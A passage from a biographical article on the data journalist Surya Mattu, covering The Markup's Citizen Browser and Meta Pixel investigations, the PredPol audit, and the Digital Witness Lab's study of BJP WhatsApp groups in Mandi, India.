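Programs on the server then removed names, comments, friends' details, private photos and anything else that might identify someone. The programs found these items partly through the labels Facebook adds for screen readers, and the team had to write several versions of them because Facebook showed different designs to different users. Nobody at The Markup looked at the unredacted pages, and the system deleted them after a month. The reporters worked from what remained, mainly public links, ads and recommendations,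 together with each panelist's age, race, location and vote. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch.

Accounts of the panel's size vary because people kept joining and leaving. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) reports more than 1,000 participants at launch. The first study of political groups used data from more than 1,900 people, and the second, covering February to June 2021, from 2,315. Waller, in *Citizen Browser*, gives a running total of over 3,500 Americans for the whole project, as well as 600 people in Germany.

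The panel was not representative. About 95% of the people invited did not complete registration, many because they distrusted the software. Among the panelists, 61% had voted for Joe Biden and 28% for Donald Trump, compared with 51% and 47% of the electorate.

That mattered less for the story about political groups, which only had to show that Facebook was still making recommendations it had promised to stop. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in October 2020 that the company had stopped recommending political groups, and Facebook repeated this twice in January 2021. Leon Yin and Alfred Ng reported on 19 January that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most to the panel in December were political. Political groups made up a quarter of the top 100 recommended to Trump voters, 15 of the top 100 for Biden voters and none for non-voters, according to The Markup's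 *Lawmaker Questions Facebook on Broken Election-Related Promise* (2021). Some of the groups contained calls to storm the Capitol.

Zuckerberg promised on 27 January to make the ban permanent. The recommendations became rarer but did not stop. Between February and June, only one of the top 100 groups was political, but just under a third of panelists saw at least one recommendation for a political group. Facebook replied that these groups made up just 0.2% of those recommended to the panel, and that it had suggested over three-quarters of them to only one person each. Both sets of figures can be right, because the panel had received recommendations for more than 460,000 groups, and 0.2% of that is about 900. The Markup had also searched only for party names and a list of politicians, which would miss many political groups.

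Documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen gave to Congress later confirmed the January finding and explained it. Facebook's staff had begun investigating on the day the story appeared, and found that its recommendation systems could take up to two days to receive the updated list of political groups. A bigger problem was that Facebook judged each group by its last seven days of posts. A group that went a week without political posts came off the list, and Facebook could recommend it again. This turnover caused almost 90% of the views that Facebook counted, according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021). The documents also matched the panel data in showing that the recommendations had nearly disappeared just after the January fix.

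### Predictive policing

Mattu returned to crime prediction with Sankin, Dhruv Mehrotra and Annie Gilbertson in an investigation that The Markup and Gizmodo published in December 2021. PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica, sold police departments software that used past crime reports to predict where crimes would happen. The reporters found millions of its predictions on an unsecured server and compared them with census data for 38 places. The software tended to send police to neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poorer residents. Crime may have been higher there, or residents may have reported more of it, so this did not show that the predictions were wrong. Sankin and Mattu tested the predictions' accuracy in 2023, after Mattu had left The Markup. Of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported.

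### The Meta Pixel

Blacklight had found the Meta Pixel on 30% of popular sites but could not show what it sent about real people, especially on pages that need a password. So in 2022 The Markup worked with Mozilla to collect that data from volunteers through a browser add-on called Rally. The best-known result was published that June in *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites*, by Feathers, Fondrie-Teitler and colleagues, with Mattu as fourth author. The reporters tested the sites of 100 leading American hospitals and found that 33 sent Facebook data when someone clicked to book an appointment. In one test, the data included the doctor's name and the search term "pregnancy termination". They also found the pixel inside the patient portals of seven health systems. On five of these, it had sent details about volunteers, such as their medications, allergic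 reactions and appointments. The data came with an IP address, which can often identify a household. Meta said it filtered out sensitive health data before storing it in its advertising systems, but The Markup could not verify this.

By the day before publication, seven hospitals had responded by removing the pixel from their booking pages, and at least five of the seven health systems had removed it from their portals. The effect on Meta is less clear. Waller, who worked on the study, later said that Meta faced warning letters from Congress and a few class actions, but that its operations "were not fazed".

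Much of the legal pressure fell on the websites. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, had already agreed in January 2022 to an $18.4 million settlement over tracking tools, without admitting wrongdoing. In December 2022 the US health department warned hospitals that sharing such data could break federal health privacy law. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the part of that guidance covering visits to public pages. This left patient portals better protected than the kind of public pages where The Markup had found most of its cases.

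A jury in San Francisco found in August 2025 that Meta had broken California privacy law by collecting data from Flo, a period-tracking app, though it did so with code for apps rather than the pixel. But The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports an audit that found Facebook, Google and Microsoft were still ignoring privacy controls that California requires. Waller's view describes Meta's business fairly well, but it leaves out the patients whose hospitals stopped sending their data to Meta.

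### Fellowships and awards

The National Press Foundation gave Hill and Mattu's smart-home story its 2018 award for technology in journalism. Mattu received a fellowship from United States Artists in 2020 and a Knight-Wallace journalism fellowship in 2021. Citizen Browser won an Edward R. Murrow Award for Excellence in Innovation. In 2023 the hospital story won Best Story at the Digiday Media Awards, and the pixel project won a National Press Club award for consumer journalism, according to Waller in *Pixel Hunt*. Mattu has also received an award from the National Association of Black Journalists.

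He left The Markup in August 2022, when he was its senior data engineer.

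## The Digital Witness Lab at Princeton and the move to Bloomberg, 2022 to 2026

Three months after leaving The Markup, Mattu was running the Digital Witness Lab, a research lab he had started with Micha Gorelick. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) announced the lab on 7 November 2022. Gorelick, an engineer and data journalist, had worked with Mattu on Citizen Browser, co-founded the New York machine-learning company Fast Forward Labs, and worked for the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

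Mattu wanted to close a gap between academic research and journalism. Academics do rigorous and precise work, he told Krakow, but their field rewards them for publishing in journals more than for affecting public policy. Many newsrooms want to affect the public but have nobody to build the tools. The lab would build software and hardware to collect data from online platforms, and journalists would report stories from the data. Mattu had already built such tools inside newsrooms, including ProPublica's Facebook extension, which he told CITP he had built himself. At Princeton he could build them for reporters elsewhere, including freelancers.

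The first project was WhatsApp Watch, which monitored how political messages and misinformation spread through WhatsApp groups. The Brown Institute, a media innovation centre at Columbia and Stanford universities, funded it with a grant for 2022 and 2023. The institute's *WhatsApp Watch team members launch the Digital Witness Lab* lists India, Brazil and the Philippines as places where the lab hoped to work with journalists.

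WhatsApp is harder for outsiders to study than Facebook. It encrypts messages end to end, has no public feed and publishes no list of its groups, so a researcher can read a group's messages only with a member's help. Mattu therefore combined data donation with automated collection.

Mattu wanted to find out whether WhatsApp's limits on forwarding worked and whether AI-generated content increased the amount of misinformation, according to Compton's November 2023 article, *Princeton's Digital Witness Lab Will Investigate How WhatsApp Misinformation Affects Elections Abroad*. He planned to compare India's 2024 election with the one in 2019. Compton calls these presidential elections, but both were general elections. The article also misdates Brazil's 2018 presidential election to 2019.

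### The video of Gauri Lankesh

One of the lab's first investigations concerned the murder of Gauri Lankesh, who edited a weekly magazine and was a prominent critic of Hindu nationalism. A gunman shot her outside her home in Bangalore on 5 September 2017. Police arrested 17 suspects, whom they linked to Hindu nationalist groups. Forbidden Stories, an organisation that continues the work of journalists who have been killed or threatened, later took up her unfinished reporting on disinformation and asked the lab to trace a YouTube video of a speech she had given in 2012.

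According to the police case files, the video played a part in the plot. *In the age of false news* (Rueckert, 2023) reports that the alleged plotters showed it to at least five members of the group, and that the man accused of firing the shots could cite lines from it. The organiser of the event where Lankesh spoke told Rueckert that she had wanted to point out how varied Hinduism is, but the edited clip kept only her remark that the religion has no father or mother. It opened with a black screen and the words "WHY I HATE SECULARISM IN INDIA".

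The video was no longer on YouTube, so Mattu's team wrote a program to search the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, for YouTube's records of it. They found several copies posted before the murder and measured how far each had spread.

The published figures for the video's reach are hard to reconcile. Mattu told Rouse (2023) that Facebook users had interacted with the copies more than 130 million times in total, and that the copies had just over 250,000 views on YouTube. Rueckert reports eight YouTube links, three of them with more than 100 million Facebook interactions, and attributes the 250,000 views to the most popular copy alone. If Mattu's totals are right, Facebook users liked, shared or commented on the video about 500 times for every YouTube view. A difference that large suggests that the two figures measured different things, even though some people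 react to posts without playing the video. The YouTube count also dates from April 2019, so it probably includes people who looked for the video after Lankesh's death.

The lab's evidence about who shared the video, and when, is more useful. In 2014 the Karnataka branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India since that year, posted it on its official Facebook page and called for "a fitting legal reply" to such speeches. Mattu and Gorelick said the post got little response but showed how far the video had spread in two years. Several other accounts had posted copies with the same wording, which may mean they coordinated.

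Mattu wrote in the title of his post about the work that the video "helped incite" the murder. The evidence for that comes from the police, who described the video as one part of a gradual indoctrination that also included religious teaching and arms training. The lab's work supports a different point, that far-right groups were presenting Lankesh as an enemy of Hinduism well before anyone planned to kill her. In September 2025, the Committee to Protect Journalists was still calling for a fast-track court to try the case (CPJ, 2025).

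### WhatsApp groups in Mandi

Srishti Jaswal, a journalist who had contributed reporting to the Lankesh investigation, became the lab's first Digital Witness Fellow in September 2023, according to CITP's *Digital Witness Lab*. She lived in Mandi, a Himalayan town of about 26,000 people in northern India. For a Pulitzer Center reporting project, *The Journey of a Propaganda Message in Indian Elections* (2024), she was following the political messages that reached people in a town like hers during an election year. The lab joined her and Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, to study how the BJP used WhatsApp in Mandi. Their story, *Inside the BJP's WhatsApp Machine*, appeared in May 2024, while India was voting.

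In the version of the story republished by the Pulitzer Center, a BJP worker says he had 500 volunteers in Mandi and about 400 WhatsApp groups. Some groups were for farmers, doctors, women or particular castes, and others were for the people who voted at a single polling booth. Party offices in Delhi sent messages every day for local volunteers to pass on.

Some groups did not look political. One was about keeping Mandi clean, and in another people asked for help with odd jobs. A local BJP leader said that volunteers used what the party called "third-party" groups for material they considered unsuitable for official groups, including jokes about opponents, falsehoods and hate speech.

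False stories could also spread through these groups without any instruction from the party. In January 2024 an electrician in the odd-jobs group posted a video of police dragging young men away. The caption claimed that the men had attacked a Hindu procession in Mumbai a few days earlier, but the police had detained them after a protest in Hyderabad in 2022. Within 10 minutes the video had reached groups with more than 1,700 members. The electrician told Rest of World that he had not known it was old.

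#### Choosing and sorting the groups

The lab focused on Prime Minister Narendra Modi's inauguration of the Ram Temple in Ayodhya on 22 January 2024. The temple stands on the site of a mosque destroyed in 1992 amid violence that killed more than 2,000 people. Many people regarded the ceremony as the start of Modi's election campaign. The Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) describes the method.

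Jaswal joined groups that people were promoting in Mandi, through public links or an administrator's invitation. The lab studied 20 of them, which had between 32 and just over 1,500 members each at the time of the ceremony. WhatsApp does not distinguish public groups from private ones, so the lab counted a group as public if it had at least six members and existed to broadcast to a community or discuss public events. It excluded groups of relatives, friends, former classmates or colleagues. The lab removed the phone numbers and display names attached to the messages.

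Six members is a low threshold, and a group that small could easily feel private to its members. A group's purpose therefore mattered more than its size. Even the smallest group in the study was well above the minimum.

The researchers then sorted the groups by who ran them. Party workers managed the political groups, which carried the name of a party or politician. Surrogate groups did not identify themselves as political, but Jaswal and her colleagues established through interviews that party workers managed or administered them. Organic groups, which party workers did not run, shared local news, religious material, jokes and morning greetings.

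The 20 groups produced 8,169 messages between 8 January and 3 February. The lab compared the three days around the ceremony with the week before.

| Type of group | Groups | Messages in the whole period | Daily average, 14–20 January | Daily average, 21–23 January | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 10 | 3,662 | 124 | 234 | 89% |
| Surrogate | 5 | 3,089 | 129 | 255 | 98% |
| Organic | 5 | 1,418 | 62 | 72 | 16% |

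On the day itself, members posted more than 940 messages, about three times the daily average of the previous week. The busiest group, a surrogate group, received 251 messages, up from its usual 69. The seven largest increases were all in political and surrogate groups.

Rest of World took this as a sign of an organised campaign. The counts alone do not establish that, because people who join a BJP group are probably keener on the temple than their neighbours and might have posted more without any prompting. Participation was also fairly broad. On 22 January, 244 accounts posted messages, 114 of them only once. The interviews are better evidence of organisation. Chetan Singh Bragta, who ran the BJP's social media in the state, said the party planned 80% of its content, often months ahead.

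#### Reading the messages

The lab could not check every message by hand, so it concentrated on the 751 that had been forwarded at least twice before reaching one of the groups. The system had failed to download the attached files for 38 of them, which left 713 to label. Most were images, and the rest included videos, audio recordings and PDFs.

Two researchers labelled each message for its subject and any positive or negative view of the BJP, the opposition Congress party, Hindus or Muslims. A third researcher reviewed disagreements and difficult cases, and the project's principal investigator settled whatever remained. The lab built them a viewer that looked roughly like WhatsApp and showed each message with the nine before it, since a picture or a joke can be hard to interpret alone.

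About 36% of the 713 messages concerned the temple. Forwarded messages rose from roughly 24 a day to 69 around the ceremony, and messages about the temple accounted for the whole increase.

| Share of forwarded messages | About the temple | Not about the temple |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Hinduism | 84% | 15% |
| Pro-Hindu | 33% | 6% |
| Anti-Muslim | 14% | 5% |
| Pro-Congress | 0% | about 2% |

Messages about a temple would be expected to concern Hinduism, so the difference in anti-Muslim messages is more informative. That difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, though it rests on only about 36 messages on one side and 23 on the other. The "pro-Hindu" label was the hardest to apply because many of the same symbols and phrases occur in both ordinary devotion and Hindu nationalism. The researchers used the label only where the link to nationalism was clear.

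None of the temple messages criticised the BJP, which is unsurprising because party workers ran 15 of the 20 groups. Jaswal had looked hard for other parties' groups and found that they either did not exist or were not popular in the area. Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University who was not part of the study, said he had found the same thing in a village in another state, where less than 1% of messages supported Congress or opposed the BJP. He attributed it to the lack of a comparable opposition network.

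The study has other limits. Jaswal joined the groups she could find, so they may differ from the hundreds of others in Mandi, and one small town cannot represent India. The lab knew how many people belonged to each group but not how many read the messages. It could not see private chats, and it may have missed messages that members deleted or set to expire. The lab also did not try to measure whether activity in the groups changed how people voted.

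#### Misinformation and labels

WhatsApp Watch was meant to track misinformation, but the Mandi study found little on that subject. The researchers recognised some falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed, but lacked the time to investigate many other messages fully. They saw no substantial difference in disinformation between temple messages and the rest, but warned that this part of the work was not comprehensive. Their labels did not include AI-generated content, which Mattu had hoped to study.

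The study bears on his question about forwarding. WhatsApp lets people forward an ordinary message to five chats at a time, but only to one at a time once it has been through five forwards. The company reported that this limit cut the spread of such messages by 70% within weeks. In Mandi, people got round the limits by copying and pasting messages into other groups. A copied message loses its forwarding history, so forwarding can fall without an equal fall in circulation. The lab's own counts of popular messages have the same weakness.

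Sinha (2024), in *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*, suggests that the BJP needed so many groups and volunteers because WhatsApp has no algorithm to push a post to millions of strangers, and administrators often remove messages that do not suit their group. A party therefore needs people inside each group. In a surrogate group, the party also controls the administrator, who decides what belongs there.

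The lab's main complaint was that WhatsApp gives users no way to know any of this. Facebook identifies political accounts and advertisements, but WhatsApp doesn't label accounts or groups as belonging to a party. Mattu told Krakow that volunteers in large groups could create a false impression of public agreement. WhatsApp could add labels without reading encrypted messages, but they would be hard to apply where they are most needed. Political groups already have the party or a politician in their names, while the people who run surrogate groups have a reason not to disclose their affiliation.

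WhatsApp told Rest of World that it briefed political organisations on its approach to safety before major elections and banned accounts that broke its terms. It did not answer when asked whether it had spoken to the BJP. Rest of World had also found a BJP worker using a WhatsApp Business account in a party group, although WhatsApp bars political campaigns from that service.

### Other countries and the move to Bloomberg

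There is far less information about the lab's work outside India. Krakow writes that WhatsApp Watch also studied how politicians used the app in Sri Lanka and South Africa, but gives no results. The lab planned to include Brazil from the start, partly because of the 2018 election. Compton cites a *Guardian* analysis of about 12,000 viral right-wing messages in Brazil, which found that roughly 42% contained false information favouring Jair Bolsonaro, the winner. Krakow does not list Brazil among the countries studied.

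The lab depended on grants. After its first year, the Brown Institute gave it more money, partly to plan how to support itself over the next few years, according to the institute's *Digital Witness Lab*.

Krakow reported in February 2025 that Mattu had left Princeton after more than two years and recently joined Bloomberg News. He became a senior software engineer on its data journalism engineering team, which helps the newsroom with investigations. He described the job as using his "programming and engineering skills in the service of journalism". Krakow does not mention a successor at the lab. An undated Brown Institute biography still describes Mattu as the lab's leader, but Waller's later interview calls him its founder and lists his job at Bloomberg.

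Mattu praised Princeton for letting him "incubate this crazy idea" of monitoring WhatsApp during an Indian election. In his new job he returned to newsroom work, which he had done for most of the previous decade.

### Views on technology and journalism

Mattu thinks people, rather than algorithms, should answer for what algorithms do. "Humans drive everything," he told Compton, and he wanted to "bring the culpability back to the people creating them". He compared his work to photojournalism and hoped to make the public picture algorithms as vividly as Upton Sinclair had made Americans picture slaughterhouses a century earlier.

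Audits alone can rarely do this because they often don't establish what caused a difference, as happened with COMPAS. In Mandi, Jaswal could identify the people behind the messages because she lived there and interviewed them.

He also argues that the discussion of accountability "needs to be a global one", because some of the worst harm happens in countries with less regulation and scrutiny than the West. This was one reason for starting with India and Brazil, which Compton describes as WhatsApp's two largest markets.

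Mattu does not regard harmful technology as inevitable. He told Compton that companies could build technology without venture capital's demand for endless growth, and that the lab should show what technology looks like when its makers follow civic values. He compared this to children's television, where viewers can feel that *Sesame Street* differs from Cartoon Network because they have grown up with both. He wanted people to learn to notice the same difference online. He expected civic and commercial services to continue side by side.

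Mattu told Krakow, "All of my work is trying to give people a sense of agency." He believes that reporting on technology often makes people apathetic, because they conclude that they are doing everything wrong and cannot change it. He would rather tell a story that relates to their own lives than expect them to learn a new technical field. He gave the example of an imaginary woman who has to travel to another state for an abortion because a prosecutor is using website tracking to find patients, and said that showing one such case would be enough.

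One case can prove a harm exists and make readers care about it, but it cannot show how common the harm is. Most of Mattu's own investigations included both a count of websites or scores and the people affected. People also cannot always act on what they learn. Someone who finds a tracker on a shopping site can shop elsewhere, but a patient who finds one on a hospital's site may have no other hospital nearby.

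Mattu tries to make his tools unobtrusive because, he told Waller, people who learn something from a good teacher forget the teacher and remember the discovery. He said Blacklight was the first project in which he felt fully in control of his creative voice, and the one that made him accept that he was a journalist. He dislikes being taken for a hacker. He grew up admiring hackers but came to think much of their image was nonsense, and he wanted to make things his mother could use. He traces his ethics partly to that wish, because he thinks a tool made unethically would shut out people like her.

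In the same interview, Waller asked Mattu how he could keep criticising technology when the heads of large companies had gained so much power and funders were withdrawing grants from projects that mentioned bias or fairness. Mattu replied that he had been listening to scientists talk about information and the brain. He drew on the neuroscientist Anil Seth's account of consciousness as something that evolved to help living things survive. He said that people who talk about artificial general intelligence and sentient machines "overlook the purpose of consciousness".

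This objection is stronger against claims about sentient machines than against claims about general intelligence. Definitions of artificial general intelligence usually concern what a system can do, and a machine might do a great deal without being conscious. The way consciousness evolved in animals also does not rule out its arising in some other way. Mattu's point was mainly about values. He thinks that critical art and research are worthwhile because they offer alternatives to the technology industry's ideas, even if those alternatives do not prevail.

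Early in his career Mattu felt he had to prove himself, and when he entered journalism he judged his work by its outcomes. He told Waller that he now puts more value on the process and the pleasure of making things. "Even if the forest is burning, planting seeds still matters," he said. Waller compared this to picking up litter, which leaves a street clean for a moment even if more rubbish comes, and Mattu agreed.
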